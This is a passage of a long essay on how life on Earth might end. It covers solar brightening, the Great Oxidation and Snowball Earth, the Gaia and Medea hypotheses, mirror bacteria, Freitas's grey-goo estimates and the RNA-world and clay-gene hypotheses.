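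Microbes would outlast the plants. O'Malley-James and colleagues estimated in 2013 that some single-celled communities could survive near the poles and at high altitudes for up to another 2.8 billion years. This is more than a billion years longer than bacteria last in the model by Franck and colleagues. If the last plants die in about 1.8 billion years and the last microbes in 2.8 billion, only single-celled life would remain for the final billion years of life on Earth. If the plants die out when Caldeira and Kasting estimated, this period would last nearly twice as long.

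Deep rock protects microbes from an impact better than it protects them from the brightening Sun. An impact heats the surface for thousands of years, which is too short for the heat to reach far down, but the Sun's heating is permanent. Heat takes roughly half a million years to spread through four kilometres of rock, by which time the rock has warmed by about as much as the surface. The deepest microbes would be the first to get too hot. Long afterwards, about five billion years from now, the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably engulf the planet.

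Unlike an ocean-boiling impact, the Sun's brightening would end all nucleic-acid life on Earth, and nothing that life had produced would carry on unless it could live elsewhere or technology had kept the planet cool. For an ecocentrist, the loss of the biosphere would be total, but it is less clear that this would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's revised definition counts extinction only if it is premature, and intelligent life that had lasted until the oceans boiled might have had time to realise most of its potential. If humanity dies out in the next few centuries, that extinction will be the existential catastrophe, more than a billion years before the Sun sterilises the planet.

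## Disasters made by life: oxygen and global ice

Living things have also changed the Earth enough to endanger one another. The largest known case is the Great Oxidation, about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen became a permanent part of the air. The oxygen came from cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that get their energy from sunlight.

### Why oxygen took so long to build up

Photosynthesis needs a source of hydrogen. Older photosynthetic microbes took it mostly from hydrogen sulphide, which is plentiful only in some places. Cyanobacteria took it from water, and *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* (Algeo and Shen, 2023) links this change to their spread. Splitting water leaves oxygen, which cyanobacteria released as waste.

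At first almost none of the oxygen stayed in the air. It reacted with iron dissolved in seawater, with volcanic gases and with minerals on land, which geochemists call oxygen sinks. Rocks record the later rise in oxygen. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* explains that older river sands contain grains of uraninite, a mineral that oxygen destroys. In younger rocks the grains disappear, and red beds, which are land sediments coloured by iron oxide, become common. Sulphur isotopes suggest that before this change the air held no more than about a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen.

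*Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* cites geochemical studies indicating that photosynthesis may have begun up to 600 million years before oxygen accumulated. Oxygen could accumulate only when cyanobacteria produced it faster than the sinks removed it. Volcanoes and freshly exposed rock kept renewing the sinks, so the common explanation that the sinks had to fill up first is only partly right.

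A shortage of phosphorus may have kept production low. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Horne and colleagues in which patches of oxygen-rich seawater send phosphorus into sediments along with dead organic matter. The sediments release it only when oxygen in the air weathers them. The earlier photosynthesis starts in this model, the more phosphorus it locks away and the longer the air takes to fill with oxygen. In some runs with a very early start, the air never fills with oxygen.

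### From poison to ice

*Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* (Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues, 2019) points out that oxygen is toxic to all life, including the organisms that breathe it. Inside a cell it picks up stray electrons and turns into superoxide and hydrogen peroxide, which damage DNA and enzymes. Animals and plants make other enzymes that break these compounds down. Many of the microbes alive 2.4 billion years ago probably had little such protection.

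Oxygen could also harm organisms indirectly, by changing the climate. Kasting and Ji, as summarised by Donoghue and colleagues, estimate that before the Great Oxidation the lower atmosphere held less than one part per million of oxygen and perhaps 100 to 10,000 times as much methane. Microbes called methanogens produced the methane, which is a strong greenhouse gas. The Sun was then about 17 per cent dimmer than today. Rising oxygen would have destroyed much of the methane and cooled the planet. Ice reflects sunlight, so a growing ice sheet causes further cooling, and beyond a certain point the ice can spread to the equator, a state geologists call Snowball Earth. It ends because rock under ice barely weathers, so carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up until the ice melts.

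Glaciers did reach low latitudes at around this time. Algeo and Shen date the Huronian ice age to between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and they emphasize carbon burial rather than methane loss as a cause of the cooling. When the remains of photosynthetic organisms settle into sediment instead of rotting, the carbon those organisms took from the air stays underground. Methane loss and carbon burial could both have contributed to the cooling.

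The timing weakens the case that oxygen triggered the Huronian glaciations. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the start of the lasting rise in oxygen to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago. If that is right, the first Huronian glaciation came before the lasting rise, and oxygen could have triggered it only through an earlier, temporary rise.

Microbes might have frozen the Earth even without oxygen. *Co-evolution of primitive methane-cycling ecosystems and early Earth’s atmosphere and climate* models the evolution of microbes that consume methane. The slow carbon cycle mostly offsets the warming caused by methane-producing microbes, but the arrival of methane consumers can trigger a global glaciation, depending on the pace of evolution.

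The other great series of ice ages, in the Cryogenian period, lasted from about 750 to 635 million years ago and coincided with a second large rise in oxygen. Methane loss and carbon burial are again possible causes. *Biological Feedbacks as Cause and Demise of Neoproterozoic Icehouse* (Janhunen, Kaartokallio and colleagues, 2007) proposes that biological feedbacks made the whole period so cold, and that the positions of the continents probably explain the individual glaciations.

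### The missing bodies

Many writers treat a mass extinction at the Great Oxidation as an established fact. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* mentions in passing that photosynthesis caused it, and *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls it one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. The second paper also says that oxygen rose to about today's level. Specialists give much lower figures. Kasting and Ji favour about 10 per cent of today's level for most of the following era, and *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* gives 1 to 5 per cent for the event itself.

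Algeo and Shen are more careful. They consider a mass extinction highly likely, because oxygen harms unprotected cells and most microbes then lived without it, but they acknowledge that direct evidence "remains scant". Microbes leave few identifiable fossils, so nobody can count the species before and after. Microbes also swap genes, so a lineage could die out after passing some of its genes to others.

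*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compares modern microbial communities at a sulphur-rich site that resembles parts of the early Earth. The communities without oxygen are extremely diverse, much more so than those in the oxygen-exposed water. This suggests that oxygen drove many kinds of microbe out of surface habitats. The study can't show how many died out, because every microbe in it belongs to a lineage that survived.

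Anaerobic organisms, which live without oxygen, still had many places to live after the Great Oxidation. Much of the ocean stayed low in oxygen for more than a billion years, and anaerobes still live in mud and deep rock. Kasting and Ji think methane could have remained at hundreds of parts per million, which would have required a great many methanogens, the anaerobes that produce it. Animal guts later became another habitat. The evidence therefore best supports a loss of habitat at the planet's surface. Nobody knows how many lineages died out, so Jebari and Sandberg claim more than the evidence can support when they call this the first *known* mass extinction.

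### Whether a later gain cancels a disaster

Oxygen lets cells get far more energy from the same food, and large, active animals depend on it. It also formed the ozone layer. Animals did not appear until more than a billion years after the Great Oxidation, and oxygen was only one of the things they needed. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* suggests that on some planets oxygen might build up too late for anything like humans to evolve before the biosphere dies.

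If the die-off was as large as Algeo and Shen suspect, the Great Oxidation was a disaster for the organisms of its time, even though animals could not have evolved without it. The later benefit to other organisms doesn't change that. If it did, nobody could classify any event as a disaster until all its consequences were known, and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs would no longer count as one, since mammals did well afterwards.

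The gain does matter to an overall judgement of value. Someone who adds up welfare over the whole history of life, as Greaves's approach suggests, could be glad that the Great Oxidation happened, because animals later benefited and the microbes it killed almost certainly felt nothing. The sum would be very different if the victims had been whales or people. The Great Oxidation is therefore a poor precedent for excusing the end of the biosphere by pointing to what machines might achieve later. It also left the anaerobes their refuges, and everything that benefited from it was still nucleic-acid life.

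### Gaia and Medea

In 1974 the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis published the Gaia hypothesis, which proposes that organisms and their surroundings form a system that keeps the planet fit for life. Late in life, Lovelock expected intelligent machines to help keep the Earth cool. The palaeontologist Peter Ward argued nearly the opposite of the Gaia hypothesis in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), named after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children. In Ward's view, organisms multiply and consume without regard to the long-term consequences, so life tends to undermine the conditions it needs. His main examples include the Great Oxidation and the Snowball Earths.

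Gaia's supporters can point to a long run of tolerable temperatures and to the recycling of scarce elements. According to Donoghue and colleagues, one supporter, Timothy Lenton, argues that over time the biosphere has captured more energy, recycled nutrients more intensely and gained mechanisms that stabilize the climate and the oxygen supply. The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell disagrees. According to *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, he concludes that major evolutionary innovations have been at least as likely to impede life as to promote it.

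Algeo and Shen's survey of mass extinctions gives Ward some support. They attribute two of the five largest extinctions since animals appeared, in the Late Ordovician and the Late Devonian, to the spread of land plants. Roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae bloomed there, and their decay used up the oxygen in the water. But Algeo and Shen blame volcanic eruptions for two of the other three and an asteroid for the last, so most of the five did not start with organisms.

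The main theoretical objection to Gaia is that natural selection has no obvious way to produce it. Selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, and an organism that benefits from a stable climate without contributing to it can do just as well as its neighbours. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* adds that even if natural selection can work without reproduction or competition, it still needs a population, and the Earth has only one biosphere. In reply, *Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) suggests that selection could work through extinction alone, since biospheres with fewer freeloaders would last longer. This could explain why surviving biospheres are stable, but it gives no reason to expect a given biosphere to become stable.

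*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) describes a mechanism that can work on a single planet. In its computer model, species affect the temperature, and the system sometimes jumps from one stable state to another. Across many runs, conditions for life still hold steady or improve on average. So a biosphere can have a Gaian tendency and still go through Medean episodes. Ward's examples count against Gaia only if it is supposed to protect life always, rather than usually. They also don't establish his own general claim, because a few disasters in four billion years are not enough to show a tendency.

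### Most biospheres may die young

Chopra and Lineweaver, in *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (2016), accept that life can stabilise a planet but think it rarely does so in time. A young rocky planet with liquid water is unstable and may tip into a runaway greenhouse or freeze over. They argue that most such planets soon become uninhabitable, and that life survives only where it quickly evolves ways to regulate greenhouse gases and the reflection of sunlight. If they are right, life in the universe would usually go extinct early, and a planet would need life to stay habitable.

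The argument assumes that lifeless planets have no strong stabiliser. The weathering thermostat could be one, since it can work without life, and it does most of the stabilising in the methane model. A young planet with little exposed land might lack it, so the assumption could hold for some planets but not others. Donoghue and colleagues note that some simulated biospheres hit a Gaian bottleneck and others don't.

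### Survivors write the record

Four billion years of unbroken life look like good evidence for Gaia, but they raise the same problem that Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid: only survivors can look back. Suppose one theory gives a young biosphere a 90 per cent chance of surviving that long and another gives it one chance in a million. Under both theories, everyone who looks back will find an unbroken history, so finding one does not favour the first. (Some philosophers would favour it anyway, because it predicts more observers.)

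The bias can also distort what observers conclude from their history. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled planets where intelligence requires six evolutionary steps, each of which would typically take a thousand times as long as the planet stays habitable. They then added disasters that send life back to the start if it has not completed the third step. With about a hundred such disasters in a planet's lifetime, the few planets that produce intelligence are those where the first three steps happened in quick succession. Their inhabitants might infer from this fast start that early evolution was easy or safe, when in fact the disasters had kept intelligence from evolving on planets with slower starts.

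Horne's phosphorus model suggests that observers also needed luck in the timing of photosynthesis. If it had evolved much earlier, oxygen might never have built up, and there would be no animals, including humans.

This bias affects only conclusions about disasters that would have left no observers. The rocks still record ice ages and extinctions that life survived, so the bias doesn't weaken Algeo and Shen's evidence about what triggered them. Evidence about disasters that leave no observers could come from other planets. For example, finding fossils on Mars of life that arose independently and soon died out would support Chopra and Lineweaver's hypothesis.

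### Exhaustion or self-poisoning

Gazeau (2026), in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, treats the planet like a spacecraft, which can fail because it runs out of supplies or because waste builds up. Which happens first depends on the size of each reserve and how fast the occupants use it. The waste side of his model has two equations:

dW/dt = bN − εW/(K + W)

dN/dt = rN(1 − W/W₀)

N is the amount of activity, such as the size of a population, and W is the stock of harmful waste. Each unit of activity produces waste at rate b. Natural processes remove waste at a rate that rises with W but never exceeds ε, and K is the waste level at which removal reaches half that maximum. Activity grows at a rate of at most r and shrinks once W exceeds W₀.

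The equations have two thresholds. The hard threshold, ε/b, is the activity at which waste production equals the maximum rate of removal. The soft threshold is lower, at ε/b times W₀/(K + W₀). In Gazeau's example, with b = 1, ε = 10, K = 5 and W₀ = 8, the hard threshold is 10 and the soft threshold is about 6.15. If waste slows activity immediately, activity always settles at the soft threshold. Activity can stay above the hard threshold only if growth responds to waste late or not at all.

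During the Great Oxidation, the growth of cyanobacteria seems to have barely slowed as oxygen, their waste product, built up. They had some protection against it, so they could keep growing even as oxygen exceeded what its sinks could absorb, and other microbes suffered most of the harm. The model cannot fully represent this because it uses a single measure of activity for both polluters and victims.

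Gazeau's own example of self-poisoning is hydrogen sulphide. Kump, Pavlov and Arthur showed that if microbes in an oxygen-free deep ocean produce enough of it, the gas can reach the surface, where it poisons organisms and damages the ozone layer. It may have contributed to the end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, but volcanic activity triggered that extinction, and the biosphere recovered. Gazeau's example of resource exhaustion comes from the studies in which a brightening Sun leaves plants without carbon dioxide, which most recent estimates place more than a billion years from now.

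Gazeau concludes that the evidence better supports exhaustion as the way the biosphere will end. He relies on the studies he cites, since he has not fitted his equations to data about the Earth. This conclusion does little to support Ward, because the Sun drives the exhaustion from outside the biosphere. Gazeau also suggests that exhaustion and poisoning might combine. As carbon dioxide runs low, the biosphere would become less able to recover, until a poisoning of the kind it once survived became fatal.

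## Human-made replicators: mirror bacteria and self-copying machines

Cyanobacteria transformed the Earth without planning anything, and people might one day make replicators that are just as mindless and disruptive. Scientists have studied the dangers of two such replicators in some detail, though neither exists yet. Mirror bacteria would be living cells built from mirror-image molecules. "Grey goo" would be a mass of microscopic machines that take organisms apart to make more machines.

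### Molecules with a left and a right hand

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but rotating one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known organisms build DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones, and nobody knows why life uses these forms.

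Molecules in a cell recognise one another largely by shape, so a mirror-image molecule often fails to fit. People can taste left-handed glucose but can't digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that researchers hope to use mirror molecules as longer-lasting drugs because enzymes quickly break down natural proteins but not their mirror images.

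A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed, including its DNA. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) points out that evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and couldn't reverse every molecule at once. If mirror bacteria ever appear on Earth, people will almost certainly have made them.

Mirror bacteria would be nucleic-acid life, since mirror DNA is still DNA, but some other artificial organisms would inherit through neither DNA nor RNA. Schmidt (2010), in *Xenobiology*, describes proposals to store genes in xeno nucleic acids (XNA), which differ chemically from both. An XNA organism could still grow, reproduce and evolve. Schmidt also counts mirror life as part of xenobiology, the study of life with such unfamiliar chemistry.

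Schmidt saw this strangeness as a safety feature. Natural cells couldn't read XNA genes, so a "genetic firewall" would stop genes from passing between the two kinds of organism. He also wanted the organisms to depend on ingredients that only people could supply. But he acknowledged that the firewall was only genetic, and that XNA organisms could still affect natural ones ecologically. Adamala and colleagues worry about this kind of ecological effect. They also doubt that an engineered dependence would hold, because evolution or human error could undo it and other people could remove it on purpose.

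### What mirror bacteria might do

The *Science* article by Adamala and colleagues appeared in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Some of the article's 38 authors had long hoped to create a mirror cell, and most at first doubted that one could be very dangerous.

The main concern about mirror bacteria is infection. Bacteria regularly enter animals through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally kills them, but it has to recognise their molecules first. In vertebrates, immune cells also cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells, which helps the body make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium inside the body might therefore multiply almost unopposed.

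Many disease-causing bacteria need special adaptations to invade a particular host. If the host's defences failed, a mirror bacterium might invade without such adaptations, so one strain could infect a very wide range of species. Biologists know less about the immune systems of plants and invertebrates, but these seem to have similar weaknesses.

Mirror bacteria might also do well in soil and water. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most natural antibiotics probably wouldn't work on them. They could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues think that many environments contain enough nutrients without handedness to support them, and that having so few enemies could make up for slower growth.

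Mirror bacteria would be more likely to cause extinctions if they could survive outside a host. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) note in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* that an ordinary epidemic limits itself, because a germ spreads less easily as its hosts become scarce. Mirror bacteria that lived in the soil could keep infecting the last members of a species.

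Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. In their technical report, which the journalist Micah Hanks quotes, they warn that the bacteria could drive vulnerable species extinct, and that losing species on which many others depend could disrupt whole ecosystems. Mirror-image viruses might reduce the number of mirror bacteria, but the researchers think they are unlikely to prevent the damage. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and fields, but not the rest of the biosphere.

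### Doubts about the danger

The Scientist ran the headline *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, but in the article the microbiologist David Relman, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, speaks only of "widespread extinctions". His co-author Michael Kay, a biochemist, says in IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria And Are They A Threat To Humanity* that there isn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

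British government advisers have raised a more specific doubt, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system, but they might also interfere with how it infects cells. This would matter a great deal for germs that have to attach to a host's cells or enter them, but less for the kind of infection that Adamala and colleagues describe, in which bacteria multiply in unprotected tissue. It is still uncertain whether they would grow fast enough there to kill the host.

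The evidence about mirror bacteria comes from isolated mirror molecules and from what biologists know about natural bacteria. Nobody has observed a whole mirror cell in an animal or an ecosystem, and a direct test would require making one. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues recommend, but these studies won't settle how a living population of mirror bacteria would behave.

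### The response in 2025 and 2026

In Think Global Health, two of the *Science* authors estimate that the technology is 10 to 30 years away. The group recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. It wants research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

Scientists have discussed these proposals at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In June 2026 the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have often defended risky research on viruses, concluded that making mirror organisms fails their risk-benefit test. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *More tedium to call out*, quotes their reasoning that if an escape could be an existential disaster, even a remote chance of one has to be taken seriously.

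On 28 July 2026, the US government published a policy that prohibits several kinds of high-risk biological research. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson (2026) in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Three days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. That claim is too sweeping given the footnote, although one country's ban can't stop laboratories elsewhere.

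The research organisation RAND published a broader strategy the same month. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the United States should work openly with China and other scientific powers, because working only with allies could provoke the competition the strategy is meant to avoid. RAND also argues that governments can't wait for warning signs, because it might already be too late to contain mirror life after the first successful experiment.

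### Grey goo

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) suggests that the physicist Freeman Dyson was one of the first scientists to worry publicly about self-reproducing machines, in a 1972 lecture. The best-known version of this worry comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He expected engineers to learn to build machines molecule by molecule and warned that some of these machines might feed and copy themselves in the wild. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves as efficient as solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial "bacteria" that ate everything could reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

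Freitas (2000) was the first to try to quantify this, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas assumed the machines would be made largely of diamond-like carbon. Organisms would be a suitable raw material because they contain both carbon and energy. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon, compared with about 0.03 per cent for the Earth's crust, where the carbon is mostly in minerals that yield no energy.

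If nothing slowed the machines down, the time they needed would be

t = τ ln(M/m)

where τ is the time in which a machine can make its own mass of new machinery, m is the mass of the first machine and M is the final mass of all of them. Freitas thought the smallest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and he took 100 seconds for τ. The carbon in the biosphere would support about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. The formula then gives about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes just to divide once.

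Real machines would be slower, because wind at 10 metres per second would take several weeks to spread them across the globe from a single starting point. Some designs also need much more sulphur than organisms contain, and collecting it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. But better designs could avoid the shortage, and the machines would spread faster from many starting points. Freitas found that waste heat sets a stricter limit.

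### Why fast machines would run hot

Breaking up one set of molecules and building another releases heat. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. For a given surface temperature T, in kelvins, Freitas calculated the shortest conversion time as

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the total heat the machines release, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates (Freitas used 0.97), σ is a physical constant and P is the sunlight that reaches the Earth, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The bracket is the heat the planet can lose beyond what it receives from the Sun.

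Freitas assumed 100 million joules (MJ) of waste heat per kilogram. For a biomass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, E is then about 5 × 10²³ joules. The table compares this case with 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the lowest figure Drexler thought possible in theory. The model leaves out the greenhouse effect and starts from an average temperature of 8 °C.

| Average surface temperature | Time at 100 MJ per kg | Time at 0.1 MJ per kg |
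|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas knew of no design efficient enough for the last column. For less efficient machines, he concluded that warming of about 4 °C would be noticeable immediately and would leave some 20 months to respond. Twenty months is probably too long, because he multiplied Drexler's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram of finished machinery by the whole mass of the biosphere. The finished machines could weigh only 23 per cent as much as the biosphere, which would cut the time to about four and a half months.

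The heat the machines give off would therefore do more to expose them than to limit the damage they could cause. They could still convert the biosphere within days if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, but satellites would detect them long before that. Slower machines would stay cooler, but Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass every year to outpace regrowth. People could find them by sampling soil and water.

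Freitas also considered machines that don't begin by eating organisms. "Grey plankton" would live on methane and dissolved carbon at the sea floor, and its heat would be detectable before it had used a billionth of the ocean's non-living carbon. "Grey lichens" would spread over bare rock in sunlight and take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere. "Grey dust" would float in the air, build itself from carbon dioxide and block out the Sun. Instruments that measure sunlight would first detect it when it blocked 1 per cent of the light, only about three and a half hours before it blocked nearly all of it. Freitas still concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect all of these threats early. For grey dust, that depends on finding the particles themselves well before they block much sunlight.

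All of this assumes that somebody builds such machines. Freitas thought they were very unlikely to arise by accident, since a machine that could digest every kind of organism would take long and deliberate work. Drexler later played down the danger too, writing in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious questions, and that machines which don't copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. If so, factories would have no reason to use self-copying ones. Someone who wanted to do harm might still build them, and Freitas's case for monitoring rests mainly on that possibility.

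### Could either of them reach every microbe?

Grey goo would have little energy to run on underground. Freitas cites estimates that bacteria make up nearly half of all biomass and live in soil, sediment and rock down to about three kilometres. Natural radioactivity and the Earth's internal heat supply at most a few millionths of a watt per cubic metre of rock, while the machines he describes need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. Oil and gas would be of little use without oxygen. Machines could in principle use the same scarce chemical energy as deep microbes, but only if they were few or very slow.

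Their waste heat wouldn't sterilise the planet either. Spread through the ocean, 5 × 10²³ joules would warm the water by less than a tenth of a degree. The surface could become far hotter for a while, but in 12 days the heat would penetrate only about a metre of rock. Microbes much deeper than that would survive, as they could after an impact that boiled the oceans.

Mirror bacteria could live in more places, perhaps including some underground. But the infections that Adamala and colleagues fear would strike plants and animals. Mirror bacteria would mainly compete with ordinary microbes, and to wipe them out they would have to win in every habitat despite being able to use fewer nutrients. They would also have trouble spreading underground. Freitas mentions field tests in which engineers injected pollution-eating bacteria into the ground and struggled to spread them because the cells stuck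 to iron minerals in the soil.

Neither mirror bacteria nor self-copying machines are likely to end all nucleic-acid life, though either might destroy most plants and animals. If mirror bacteria somehow displaced every natural microbe as well, nucleic-acid life would still continue, because mirror cells also use nucleic acids. A mirror strain might even preserve the gene sequence of the natural bacterium its makers copied, but few people would think that made up for the loss of every other species.

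### Why copying is not enough

Grey goo would be life's successor only in the loosest sense, as something human engineers had made that took the place of living things. It might meet Trifonov's definition of life if its copies varied, but hardly anyone would call this a succession, because the goo would have no thoughts or experiences and no memory of the world it had consumed. Drexler made a similar point in 1986, writing that such replicators might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass and that being superior in an evolutionary sense "need not make them valuable".

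If a machine takeover were justified because machines reproduce better than organisms, or because fitter forms have always replaced less fit ones, grey goo would be justified too. Anyone who rejects grey goo therefore needs another reason to accept intelligent machines, such as what they would think, feel or preserve.

The first cells were mindless replicators too, and their descendants include people, so grey goo might also evolve intelligence. But it might not evolve at all, or it might evolve without becoming intelligent. Even if it did become intelligent, the value would lie in the minds that eventually appeared, and that later gain would not cancel the disaster, just as it did not with the Great Oxidation.

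Another reply is that bacteria, like grey goo, do little except survive and reproduce, yet some people think a planet with bacteria is better than a dead one. They may value bacteria for their variety, their role in ecosystems or their four billion years of history. Grey goo would have none of these at first. An ecocentrist can therefore reject grey goo without claiming that only minds matter, and can also ask what intelligent machines would leave of the living world.

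## Earlier replacements of one genetic material by another

DNA may not have been the first genetic material on Earth. Many researchers think RNA carried genes before it, and the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith thought clay crystals came before RNA. Some writers on machine intelligence treat this history as a precedent. They argue that if life has already changed its genetic material once or twice, the replacement of DNA by machines would only be another change of the same kind.

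### The RNA world

Proteins copy a cell's DNA, but the cell needs the instructions in DNA to make those proteins, so it is hard to see how either could have come first. RNA could have come before both because it can do the job of each, though less well. Like DNA, it stores information as a sequence of four chemical "letters". A strand of RNA can also fold into a shape that speeds up a chemical reaction, and biochemists call such a strand a ribozyme. The RNA world hypothesis proposes an early stage of life in which RNA stored the genes and did much of the chemical work that proteins do now.

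The best evidence for this comes from the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in every cell. It contains dozens of proteins, but the part that links amino acids into chains is made of RNA. *Indirect Formation of Peptide Bonds as a Prelude to Ribosomal Transpeptidation* notes that no protein sits right beside this part and that its RNA appears to be much the same in every kingdom of life. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that the first ribosome could have been entirely RNA, as *Ribosomes* recounts. In *The selfish ribosome*, Krupovic and Koonin (2026) describe experiments in which pairs of RNA fragments, each as short as 67 letters, linked amino acids without any protein. The yields in such experiments have been tiny.

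Cells make the building blocks of DNA only by modifying those of RNA, which also suggests that they depended on RNA before they had DNA. *The Place of RNA in the Origin and Early Evolution of the Genetic Machinery* adds that cells use DNA's building blocks only to make DNA, while RNA's building blocks also carry energy and serve as raw material for other compounds.

None of this proves that RNA ever stored a cell's genes, and the same paper argues that it didn't, since no living cell has an RNA chromosome. RNA can carry genes, as it does in some viruses, but those viruses rely on proteins to copy it. An RNA world would have needed RNA that could copy RNA. Until recently, the laboratory ribozymes that came closest were at least 200 letters long and too slow and inaccurate. Krupovic and Koonin think a new 45-letter ribozyme could change this. It can make itself and its complementary strand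 with 94 per cent accuracy, though only from ready-made three-letter pieces. If that figure applies to each letter, about one copy in 16 would be free of errors.

### How DNA took over storage

To switch from RNA to DNA, life needed at least two new abilities. It had to make DNA's building blocks by removing an oxygen atom from RNA's, and it had to copy RNA sequences into DNA. *A reverse transcriptase ribozyme* describes an RNA strand that can do the copying, although it handles some sequences poorly. Once genes existed in both forms, DNA was better for long-term storage because its backbone is much more stable than RNA's.

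DNA is also copied more accurately than RNA. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) gives error rates of one letter in 10,000 to one in a million for RNA, and one in 100 million to one in 10 billion for DNA. More accurate copying makes longer genomes possible. The genomes of the RNA viruses in the paper's comparison have at most about 30,000 letters, while those of cells have between a million and 100 billion.

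The order of events is uncertain. Lundin, Berggren and colleagues (2015), in *The Origin and Evolution of Ribonucleotide Reduction*, explain that removing the oxygen atom requires a highly reactive intermediate, which a ribozyme probably couldn't handle. They therefore explore the possibility that the reaction began after cells had proteins. *Viruses and cells intertwined since the dawn of evolution* discusses a proposal that viruses switched to DNA first, because DNA protected them from cellular enzymes that cut up RNA.

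The change of genetic material need not have changed what the genes specified. RNA and DNA letters pair with one another, so a gene could pass from either material to the other with its sequence intact.

### Crystals as the first genes

Cairns-Smith thought RNA was too complicated to have arisen without help. In *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982) he proposed that a simpler genetic material came before it. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins explains the reasoning in chapter 6 of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) by comparing life to a stone arch. An arch stands only when it is complete, so the stones need support until then. Builders can lay them over a heap of stones and then take the heap away. DNA and proteins now depend on each other like the stones of an arch, and Cairns-Smith looked for the earlier support that had since disappeared.

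His candidate was clay, and the takeover would have happened in roughly four steps:

1. Clay crystals grow in water by adding layers. Each new layer copies the flaws in the layer below, and when a crystal breaks, the pieces carry the pattern elsewhere and grow.
2. Some patterns spread more than others because of their effects on their surroundings. Dawkins imagines a clay that dams streams, dries out in the pools behind the dams and blows away as dust to other streams. He admits that this example is his own flight of fancy.
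3. Some crystals help to form organic molecules that in turn help the crystals grow or hold together. RNA is one of these molecules and at first only coats the clay.
4. RNA starts to copy itself. It does this so much better than clay that the crystals are no longer needed.

The evidence that RNA replaced clay as a genetic material is weak. Clay crystals can multiply, but they can evolve only if new crystals inherit differences. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry objected that nobody had convincingly demonstrated such inheritance, in a passage that Tim Tyler's collection *A. G. Cairns-Smith* reproduces. They also doubted that clay could become complex enough to support a working RNA system.

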